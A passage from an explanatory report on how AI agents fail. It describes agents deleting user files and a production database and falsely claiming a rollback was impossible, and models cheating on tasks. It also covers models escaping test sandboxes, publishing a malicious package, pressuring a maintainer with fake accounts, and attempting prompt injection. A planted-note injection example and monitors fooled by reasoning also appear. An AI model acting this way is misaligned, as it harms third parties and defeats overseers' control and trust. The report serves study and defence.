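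The account is good evidence that the loop happened but much weaker evidence about which model did the job better, because Catovic does not report how many tasks the trial included or how often each model's final answers were right. Funnel kept using GLM, and Catovic writes that GLM-5.2 now works well there and that the company has since moved to GLM-5.3.

### A folder that did not exist

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI on a Windows computer. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files there to "anuraag_xyz project". Gupta has since deleted his post about what followed, but Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, retells it after reading the transcript, and a Hacker News discussion preserves some of the wording and commands. The run went as follows:

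1. The agent explained that it could not rename the folder it was in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files into it.
2. It ran `mkdir` to create the new folder beside the old one. The command failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, then tried to move the remaining subfolders individually.
4. It listed the old folder, saw no files, and declared this stage complete.

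Gupta then found that the files were gone and asked the agent to undo the move. The agent searched for them in the folder that had never existed and finally wrote, "I have lost your data."

The agent checked its work in step 4 by looking at the source folder, but that folder would have been empty whether the files had been moved or lost. Listing the destination would have exposed the problem, and doing so after step 2 would have saved the files. A news report archived by the AI Incident Database, *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), attributes much the same diagnosis to Gupta, that the agent never read back what it had written.

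How the files disappeared is less certain. Gupta argued that Windows renames a file when the folder it is being moved to doesn't exist, so each file overwrote the one before. Hacker News readers disputed this. One wrote that `move` with a wildcard stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another pointed out that overwriting would have left one file with the folder's name, and the listing showed no such file.

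The evidence that `mkdir` failed is also weaker than most retellings suggest. The agent wrote that the command "likely failed silently", but this was a guess by the same model that had misread the situation. One reader suspected that the harness had blocked the command because the new folder lay outside the project. If so, the harness contributed to the loss by not making the refusal clear to the model. Command-line programs normally return a number when they finish, with zero for success, and a harness can put that number at the top of every result.

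Vanlightly doubts that an agent so wrong about the state of the files should attempt the repair. In another case that month, an agent from the coding service Replit deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's production database and told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Vanlightly recommends arranging recovery outside the agent, with read-only backups, versioned data, and a log that records each operation before it runs.

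Agents with newer models still delete files by mistake. Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files in Codex. Most often, the model had tried to change the setting that stores the location of the user's home folder so that it could create a temporary folder, and had then deleted the home folder itself. The deletions mostly happened when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox to confine it to part of the computer.

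### Twenty-two silent failures

Gupta noticed the loss within minutes. In a system that runs unattended, a misread result can go unnoticed for weeks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends messages and digests to its user. From 9 April to 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while its automated indicators showed no problem. The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation, and 827 other automated checks.

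Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The environment differs from what the code expects | 1 | An old version of the command shell disabled a monitoring script's own alarm |
| The design rests on a false assumption | 4 | A parser counted lines in a model's output, and the model sometimes left one out |
| Software discards an error or strips out its cause | 5 | A used-up quota reached the operator only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
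| An error becomes plausible false output | 4 | A digest reported an industry crisis that had not happened |
| Someone misses an operational step, or a diagnostic tool is blind | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

One malformed character in text the system had collected led it to report a crisis that didn't exist. The character caused a job to send a truncated request, and the server returned an error. A logging function then wrote the error message to the channel that the next program read as data. A model asked to find themes across the collected notes received error messages among them and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after the company that hosts AI models. The system delivered the analysis as a routine digest. Sending log messages to the separate error channel would have prevented this.

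In another incident, the agent finished a task and saved a note as `HEARTBEAT.md`, a name the surrounding software reserved for a control file. Once that file had any content, the software instructed the model to answer with a fixed acknowledgement whenever nothing needed attention, and a later component removed that acknowledgement from outgoing messages. The user received no replies for 13 hours, although every component behaved as designed.

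The tests missed such failures partly because they were based on the developers' assumptions. In one incident, 12 tests passed on text with a heading format that the real program never produced. The developers tested on Linux, but the assistant ran on a Mac. Another 67 checks had tested nothing for months, because the software read the wrong field for their code and ran an empty instruction instead. Many faults also lay between components, where no test ran. In the 60-day failure, macOS had blocked a backup. It also blocked the tools that Wu used to investigate, and their empty output looked normal. As with the agent that listed an empty folder, the output was the same whether there was nothing to find or the tools lacked permission to look.

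Comparing the 4,286 tests with the 22 incidents reveals little about how good the tests were, because the study could not include failures that a test caught. Wu's more informative review of the first 15 incidents found that the existing automated checks could not have fully caught any of them in advance and would have given partial warning of two. Checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring. A person reading the assistant's messages discovered about 70% of the silent failures, though Wu concedes that this operator may be unusually attentive.

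The evidence comes from a single system and its operators. Wu and Claude, which helped build the system and drafted the paper, classified the incidents without independent raters. Many of the faults would also occur in software without a language model. Even one of the four cases of plausible false output came from an ordinary fallback script, which output leftover headings as a weekly review after the model call had failed.

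*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a better idea of how often silent failures occur, though for a narrower kind of work. It examined 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks on two security-focused datasets and confirmed 170 silent failures. In these tasks, an agent's code could pass its unit tests and still be insecure.

### Errors over many steps

A small error rate per step becomes a large one over a long task. Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened in the others. The probability that the whole task succeeds is then p multiplied by itself n times:

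```
P(task succeeds) = p^n

0.99^20 = 0.818
0.95^20 = 0.358
```

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 20-step task about 82% of the time, while one that gets 95% right completes it about 36% of the time.

Detection and retry change these figures considerably. Let d be the probability that the agent or harness notices a failed step, and allow one retry with the same chance of success. A step now succeeds either at once, or by failing, being noticed and succeeding on the retry:

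```
r = p + (1 − p) × d × p

P(task succeeds) = r^n
```

With p = 0.95 and d = 0.9, r = 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.99275, and a 20-step task succeeds 86% of the time. The table gives the 20-step success rate for several values of d.

| Success per step | No retry | Half of failures noticed | 90% noticed | All noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 90% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 59% | 86% | 95% |

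Extra retries add little when many failures go unnoticed. With p = 0.95 and half of failures noticed, even unlimited retries leave the success rate at 59%, because nobody retries a step that appears to have worked.

Steps in real tasks are rarely independent, and the formula can err in either direction. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and every step succeeds, while the other half are hard and each step succeeds 90% of the time. The average is still 95% per step, but the agent completes 56% of its 20-step tasks instead of the 36% the formula predicts, because the failures cluster in the hard tasks. The formula also counts a task as failed if a single step fails, but an agent can often recover from a useless search by running another.

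Retries can all fail for the same reason. No repetition of GLM's query could return the missing rows, because the tool never showed more than 20 rows. If each repetition had had an independent 5% chance of returning them, 113 failures in a row would happen only about three times in a thousand. Checks can also share a flaw with the work they check. Wu added a daily review by a language model, which found real problems but also wrongly reported that a complete message had been cut off.

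An early mistake can also make later steps more likely to fail, as happened after Gemini CLI mistook the missing folder for a real one. *Before the Fall* measures this by replaying a failed run many times from some point in the middle and comparing the failure rate with that of runs from the beginning. If both rates are high, the agent probably could not do the task at all. If the rate is much higher from the middle, something earlier in the run raised the chance of failure. The 120 test tasks involve calendars, refunds, files and inventories, and the agents use Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models.

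Some steps are unsafe to retry after an error. If a refund goes through but the confirmation gets lost, a second attempt pays the customer twice. Many payment services therefore let the caller attach a unique key to each request, and they ignore any repeat with the same key. The harness has to reuse the original key when it retries, since a model that rewrites the call may generate a different one.

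## Security failures that need both the model and its surroundings

A maintainer can usually patch a security flaw in a single component. For example, Gemini-CLI let text in a message run as a shell command, which a harness can prevent by passing the message to the program without using the shell. There is no equally simple fix when text returned by a tool redirects the model, or when the model misjudges where it is and its surroundings let it act on the mistake.

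### Instructions inside a tool result

Suppose customer accounts have a notes field that outsiders can fill in through a contact form. Someone writes a note saying that whoever handles this account should also change the billing email to a new address. A support worker asks the agent to rename the account. The agent fetches the record, reads the note and sends an update that changes both the name and the billing email.

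This is prompt injection, in which the model receives text as data and follows it as an instruction. The service returned what it had stored, the harness delivered it unaltered, and the update was a valid call. The harness labels the note as a tool's reply, but the label is more text in the same string. Training can teach a model to give such text less weight, but nothing in the format forces it to. A language model has no separate input for text it must not obey, unlike a database, where a developer can send the query and a customer's text separately so that the database never reads the text as part of the command.

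A filter that deleted every instruction from tool results would break useful agents. For example, an agent that installs a program has to read and follow the installation guide. Whether an agent should follow a given instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and the agent may not be able to tell either from the wording.

Developers therefore also limit what a misled model can do. In the account example, the harness could block any change to a billing address until the worker confirms it. This works even if the model follows the note every time, though workers who did ask for the change must click once more.

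Newer models seem to resist injected text somewhat better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation. The card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In the agent tests, which left out the released product's extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. A developer who upgrades for better resistance to injected text may therefore get a model that is easier for a malicious user to direct.

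Attack success rates from different tests cannot show a trend. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people try to make models misbehave, through prompt injection or by asking directly. In a spring 2025 contest, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts on 22 models succeeded, or 3.4% (Gray Swan, 2025). Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a rate of 2.8% for a November 2026 contest with 5.7 million attempts. The models, contestants and challenges had all changed, so the lower rate does not show that models became more secure. The average also depends on which models people chose to attack, since rates in the later contest ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

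The unit of counting matters just as much. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

```
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

p = 0.003, k = 1       0.3%
p = 0.003, k = 100     26%
p = 0.003, k = 1000    95%
```

Two developers could report 0.3% and 26% for equally resistant models. Real attempts are also not independent, because text that failed once will mostly fail again if resent, and a skilled attacker learns from each refusal.

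### Four break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It discovered a fourth incident in August, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

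All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look, and Anthropic had switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do.

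In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user data and deleted an account. The model described the company as real in its reasoning, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the practice network.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. An internal research model also decided that it was working on a replica of the entire internet and entered an outside company's systems. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

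The last incident found involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that accidentally made its own target unreachable. The model tried to abort the task, but the harness was misconfigured and the abort command failed. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and it also broke into a third party's machine. A working abort command might have prevented the break-in.

### Why Anthropic changed its verdict

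In July Anthropic called the incidents it had found "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In September it judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models had acted against their developer's intentions in ways that a mistaken prompt did not excuse. It said the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the targets were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. It also conceded that it should not have based strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude said they were.

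The main evidence comes from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each tool result from the PyPI run, by itself, to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies said yes for 79% of the results. During the run, the model clearly read new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as part of a simulation in 72% and did not address the question in 27%. The comparison is uneven because nobody asked the model this question during the run. That could explain why it did not address the question in 27% of its actions, but not why it described the evidence as simulated in 72%.

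Anthropic also edited the record of the run and let the model continue from there. When Anthropic added stronger signs of a real internet just before the model settled on its plan, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

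A reminder of which systems were in scope lost its force quickly:

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

This is a reason for anyone building a harness to repeat a limit close to the action it governs, and a stronger reason to enforce the limit in software.

Opus 4.7 responded to different information. Evidence that the company was a real, long-established business barely changed how often the model engaged with the company's systems (69% without the evidence, 67% with it), unsurprisingly, since its output already described the company as real. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of that engagement was read-only. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. The missing statement of scope therefore looks like a root cause for Opus 4.7.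 The case is weaker for Mythos 5, which continued despite considerable contrary evidence.

The set-up was a root cause of every incident. Anthropic says none of them would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, which doesn't rule out that the models were also at fault. Isolation is the most dependable fix for a test range, but it doesn't help with an agent that needs the internet for its work.

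Anthropic tested a monitor that reads an agent's record afterwards, including its reasoning. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Removing the reasoning doesn't always help, though. In the research model's run, the monitor found nothing in the tool calls and results alone, and it flagged the run only because the model had written about the harm. The classifiers that screen released models for cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic tested them on.

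### The same attack with different facts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident that month, but it had connected the models to the internet on purpose. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with several models. In 10 of them, an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs among the 43 with Mythos 5.

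In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to use prompt injection to redirect other people's AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated what would have stopped the model. The AISI researchers used compaction, a common harness feature that replaces the history with a summary when a run grows too long for the model's input. The model then continues from the summary. They took a summary from just before the malicious submission and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and that the internet was real.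 They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated tool results so that nothing reached the real internet. In separate replays, they stopped the run and asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

The added information changed what Mythos 5 said about an attack but didn't stop it from attacking. After about four additions, it said more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays, which is far fewer but still too many for an operator to accept.

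Sixteen additions failed here, although one blunt sentence had largely worked in Anthropic's replays. Placement could explain the difference, though neither group tested this directly. Anthropic put its sentence in the latest tool result, before the model had committed to publishing the package, whereas AISI put its additions in a summary of work that had already led up to the attack.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for carrying on. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model they compared.

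Five of the six other models in these replays (Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. The sixth, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question they were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

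### Attack rates by version

Both organisations then built larger simulated tests. Anthropic's capture-the-flag test could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Its sandbox test gave models software tasks that they could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of their environment. AISI wrote 100 scenarios in which the model resumes a cybersecurity challenge after failed attempts, and counted the runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. A dash means that the test did not include the model.

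| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Sandbox escape attempt (Anthropic) | Malicious code sent to an outsider (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Opus 5.5 | – | – | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 32% |

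Mythos 5.1 scored 33% in one capture-the-flag test and 0.3% in the other. AISI counted only the last stage of an attack, while Anthropic counted many kinds of harm and used an automated auditor that tried to provoke them. A buyer with Anthropic's figure for one model and AISI's for another could easily rank the two models in the wrong order.

Within AISI's column, rates fell in the later Claude models and rose in the later OpenAI models. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the same rise, which AISI found when it tested GPT-6 Astra before public release. GPT-5.5's rate of zero offers limited reassurance, because the reasons it gave for not attacking were mostly practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A more capable model that held back for the same reasons as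 GPT-5.5 might get past those obstacles and attack.

### When a model suspects a test

A model that realises its surroundings are simulated may attack because nobody can get hurt, so the test overstates the danger. The test can also understate the danger, if the model recognises that somebody is testing its conduct and holds back.

Suppose a model never attacks when it identifies a run as a possible test of its conduct, and attacks in 60% of all other runs. If it identifies 2% of runs as possible tests, the measured attack rate is about 59%. If the next version identifies 90% of runs as possible tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate drops to 6%. The new version would be just as dangerous in any run it did not identify as a possible test.

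Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of AISI's runs, and the later Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment. Counting only the runs without such remarks would not show whether better alignment was the cause, because models do not write down everything that influences them.

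Anthropic is more optimistic. In its own simulations, biased reasoning was rarer in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos 5, and adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it further. The newer models were also less likely to do severe harm even in runs where they concluded that the environment was fake, which is some evidence of a real change. But AISI's doubt remains, because a model can conclude that its environment is fake and also suspect that someone is judging its conduct.

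GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so AISI left it out of the replays. Its 32% attack rate might be lower on a real network. But the attacks still broke the task's rules, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Cybersecurity exercises ask a model to attack something, so they are a poor guide to office work. The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario,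 an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and the storage system allowed the deletion. This freed the space, but the agent finished without reporting what it had done.

Gray Swan publishes each model's rate as an average over the 25 scenarios. The table shows eight of the 20 models. The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

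| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is too wide to be an accident of scoring, but small differences mean less. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, as would one that cheated 4% of the time in all 25, but a developer would handle the two very differently. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't check whether each scenario's rules were clear. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better here too.

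Gray Swan's rates for newer models also can't be compared directly with AISI's earlier ones, because the tasks and the definition of cheating were different. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports AISI's results from 475 cybersecurity runs per model, including cheating rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Opus 4.7. Gray Swan's much lower rates are therefore not evidence of a steep fall in cheating.

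A model that cheats on small tasks may be more likely to cheat on larger ones. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face break-in and ran it on eight of its production models, including Mythos 5. None of them carried out the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that reward cheating did so in 38% of runs. That variant is an extreme case, and nobody has measured whether a model that cheats in 4% of ordinary tasks is more likely to attack than one that cheats in 1%.

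## How taxonomies of agent failures are organised

Earlier sections drew on several failure taxonomies, which are sets of categories with rules for applying them. Chen and colleagues grouped bug reports by what the model did, Wu grouped incidents by how the error escaped notice, and Soni labelled failed tasks by how the agent misused a tool.

Developers use taxonomies to count failures, diagnose them and choose repairs, and a taxonomy that works well for one purpose may work badly for another. For counting, categories need to be easy to recognise and must not overlap. "The user saw an error message" is such a category, but it doesn't identify the fault to fix. For diagnosis, categories need to describe causes, which take longer to establish and are easier to disagree about. The choice of repair also depends on who will make it, since a developer who uses a model through an API can rewrite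 a tool description but cannot retrain the model.

### From traces to categories

Most taxonomies start from a pile of traces or bug reports. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, began with 13,602 closed issues and accepted code changes from 40 agent projects, and drew a random sample of 385 in proportion to the kinds of project. They then worked in three stages:

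1. They gave each item descriptive labels, such as "token limit overflow", without a fixed list to choose from (open coding).
2. They grouped related labels into broader categories.
3. They arranged the categories under the main parts of an agent.

Two of the researchers read the items in batches of 25 and met after each batch to settle disagreements and sharpen the rules.

The sample size comes from a standard formula. To estimate a share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, in the worst case where the true share is one half, a researcher needs:

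```
n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384.2, rounded up to 385
```

A sample of 385 reports is enough for common categories but not for rare ones. A fault behind one report in 500 has a 46% chance of being absent from a sample of that size (0.998^385 ≈ 0.46).

A taxonomy is of little use if two people apply it to the same traces and get different counts. The usual measure of agreement between two labellers is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

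```
kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)
```

Here po is the share of items the two annotators agree on, and pe is the share they would agree on if each chose labels at random but kept their own overall proportions. Suppose Ana and Ben both label the same 100 failures as the fault of either the model or the harness.

| | Ben: model | Ben: harness |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: model | 40 | 10 |
| Ana: harness | 20 | 30 |

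They agree on 70 of the 100 failures, so po is 0.70. Ana blames the model in 50% of cases and Ben in 60%, so pe is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. If instead both blamed the model for 88 failures and the harness for 2, and each blamed the model for 5 that the other blamed on the harness, they would agree on 90%. But kappa would fall to 0.23, because two people who each blame the model 93% of the time would agree on 87% of cases by chance.

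Kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, can rise without anyone learning more about the failures. In the study by Shah and colleagues, two annotators judging which projects to include first reached a kappa of 0.32, then 0.83 after they discussed their disagreements and refined the criteria. The higher value measures agreement on project selection, so it doesn't show how consistently new annotators would apply the fault categories.

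Labellers also need a rule for traces with several errors. The 148 annotated traces in *TRAIL* (2025) contain 841 errors, more than five per trace. *Aegis* (2025) labels only the first subtask that fails, and ignores corrected mistakes that don't affect the outcome. This avoids counting the consequences of one mistake as new failures, but the earliest failed step isn't always the right place for a repair. In the case of the erased billing address, for example, the thin tool description predated the run.

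### Sorting by component

Winston and Just organise failures by root cause and link each cause to the components that may contain the defect. They surveyed the literature in January 2024 and studied two systems from 2023 in detail. Gorilla, a further-trained version of Meta's LLaMA model, reads a request such as "summarise this article" and writes a call to a suitable machine-learning model. Chameleon gives a general model such as GPT-4 a set of 13 tools, including web search and an image captioner, and the model plans which to run to answer school-level questions.

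For Gorilla they read about 5% of the failures, described each in free text, grouped the descriptions and wrote a program to label the rest. Gorilla had failed on 445 of 1,775 requests. In 267 of these it chose a real tool of the wrong kind, and in the other 178 the evaluation found no valid tool in its output. Models have improved too much since then for these rates to say anything about current agents, but the categories still apply:

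| Root cause | Example | Where the defect may be |
|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | The model calls a tool that doesn't exist | Model, search step or tool documentation |
| Tool input | The model invents an argument name | Model, search step or tool documentation |
| Tool output | The model misreads what the tool returned | Model or tool documentation |
| Output format | The call is right but lacks the marker that identifies it | Model |
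| Tool set | No available tool can do the task | Tool set |
| Tool error | The image captioner describes a picture wrongly | Tool |

Winston and Just name the output-format category "constrained decoding", although it includes models that were merely asked to follow a format.

The table helps with repair because each row narrows the search to a few components. Winston and Just include the harness, the software that runs tool calls, in their diagram of a typical system, but they don't trace any of their six causes to it. Gemini-CLI's backtick bug, where the shell ran part of a harmless message as a command, therefore has no obvious row.

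Winston and Just also found tool failures behind answers scored as correct. In Chameleon's published evaluation, 28% of the correct answers came from a rule that picked the first option whenever the tools produced no valid result. Sampling only the wrong answers would have missed these failures. Gorilla's scoring accepted any real tool from the right subject area. Winston and Just checked 30 answers that had passed and found that none of the accompanying code ran as written, and only four pieces of code did the task after small repairs. However, Gorilla's training had covered only the call itself.

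### Separating the fault from its symptom

Shah and colleagues label each item with its fault, its visible symptom and its root cause, because a component label does not record how anyone would notice the problem. In one case, an update to OpenAI's client library dropped support for a parameter called `request_timeout`, and requests from the AutoGen framework began to fail. The fault is the framework's outdated call, the symptom is the failed requests, and the root cause is what the researchers call "model interface instability".

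One taxonomy sorts agent faults into 34 types in 14 categories. Infrastructure accounted for 155 faults, including 72 in managing software dependencies. Reasoning and control accounted for 86, context and memory for 67, and tools and outside services for 62. Only 11 were faults in calling a tool. That number is low partly because of where the data came from. A developer can close a report about a broken installation by changing the code, but may have no code to change when a model ignores a correct result.

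With three labels per item, the researchers could look for pairs that occur together. They measure the strength of a pair by its confidence, the share of items with one label that also have the other:

```
confidence(X → Y) = items with both X and Y / items with X

installation error → dependency drift      26 / 28 = 0.93
odd agent behaviour → complex state        12 / 24 = 0.50
```

"Dependency drift" means that an outside library has changed in a way the framework did not expect. It is evidently the first thing for a developer to check after an installation error. When the agent just behaves oddly, the most likely cause accounts for only half the cases.

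Some of the other pairs add little information because their labels describe nearly the same thing. "Exception handling failure" often appears as "unhandled exceptions", whose most common root cause is "error propagation failures". A developer who already knows that the program failed to catch an error learns almost nothing from the third label. "State management complexity" is also a doubtful root cause. It explains why state management mistakes are easy to make, but to fix one, a developer needs a more specific cause, such as two steps that build the same record with different fields.

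The researchers also surveyed 145 practitioners, and 83.8% said the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered. This is good evidence that the categories are familiar to developers, but the survey didn't test whether developers would assign the same failure to the same category.

### Sorting by stage, skill or harm

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) in 2025 for systems in which several agents share a task, and much of the later work uses it as a reference point. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports that the team examined seven frameworks on more than 200 tasks, and that its human labellers agreed with a kappa of 0.88. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups, which roughly follow the course of a run. In one reported breakdown, specification and system design problems made up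 about 42% of failures, misalignment between agents 37%, and failures to verify the work or stop at the right time 21%.

The groups show where in the run a problem arose but often leave its cause open. MAST's "step repetition" mode fits the agent at Funnel that ran one query 254 times. It would also fit if the tool had clearly marked the preview as incomplete and the model had ignored the warning. The first case calls for a better tool, and the second for a better model or a repeat detector. Comparisons between systems also need care. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which uses MAST to label failed runs, points out that several modes can occur only when agents communicate, so a system whose agents never exchange messages will automatically score well on them.

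In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues sort failures by the ability the agent seems to lack. They analysed about 10,000 runs by seven models on four benchmarks and divided the failures into those of action and planning, monitoring, and evaluation of the outcome. They link each type to skills such as tracking the state of a task, correcting mistakes and following a policy.

This arrangement suggests training as the repair. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), which describes a different system from the one of the same name above, compares successful and failed runs to find missing abilities, builds a practice environment for each, and trains small additions to the model on them. This raised the score on a customer-service benchmark by 15.3 points. However, developers need access to the model's weights to make this repair, and a model may seem to lack an ability it has. In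 Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests, whether Qwen3-8B called a tool depended on the wording of the question, so a label such as "cannot use tools" would have led its developer to retrain a model that needed a different prompt.

Security teams care more about who could get hurt and who could exploit the failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) counts more than 30 failure modes in the list for agents published by Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, has a list of ten for agents, including goal hijacking and tool misuse. Such a scheme separates failures that look alike in the customer database. An agent might erase a billing address by accident, which loses the company a record, or change it because of a planted note, which sends the invoices to an attacker. Knowing the harm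 helps a team decide which problem is more urgent, but is little help in deciding where to make the repair, since the same confirmation step would help with both.

### Merging sixty categories into six

Albayaydh and colleagues tried to combine the many existing taxonomies. They listed more than 60 categories from 27 papers, merged those that seemed to overlap, and arrived at six clusters: tool calls, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety and security, and the validity of measurements. The last cluster covers failures of the test rather than the agent, such as benchmark answers leaking into training data.

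Merging the categories loses distinctions that matter for fixing failures. For instance, the researchers grouped invented tool names with wrong numbers of calls because both concern identifying tools. A harness can catch an invented name by checking it against a list of available tools, but that check won't catch a model that calls a real tool three times when once would do.

Albayaydh and colleagues built their clusters from categories that independent teams had already drawn up. They take some reassurance from the similarity between the two sets of boundaries, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if they had made the clusters independently. Their pairing of MAST's verification group with their own measurement cluster is also doubtful, because the MAST group covers agents that fail to check their work, while the cluster covers researchers who misjudge a benchmark. They acknowledge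 that another team might draw the boundaries differently.

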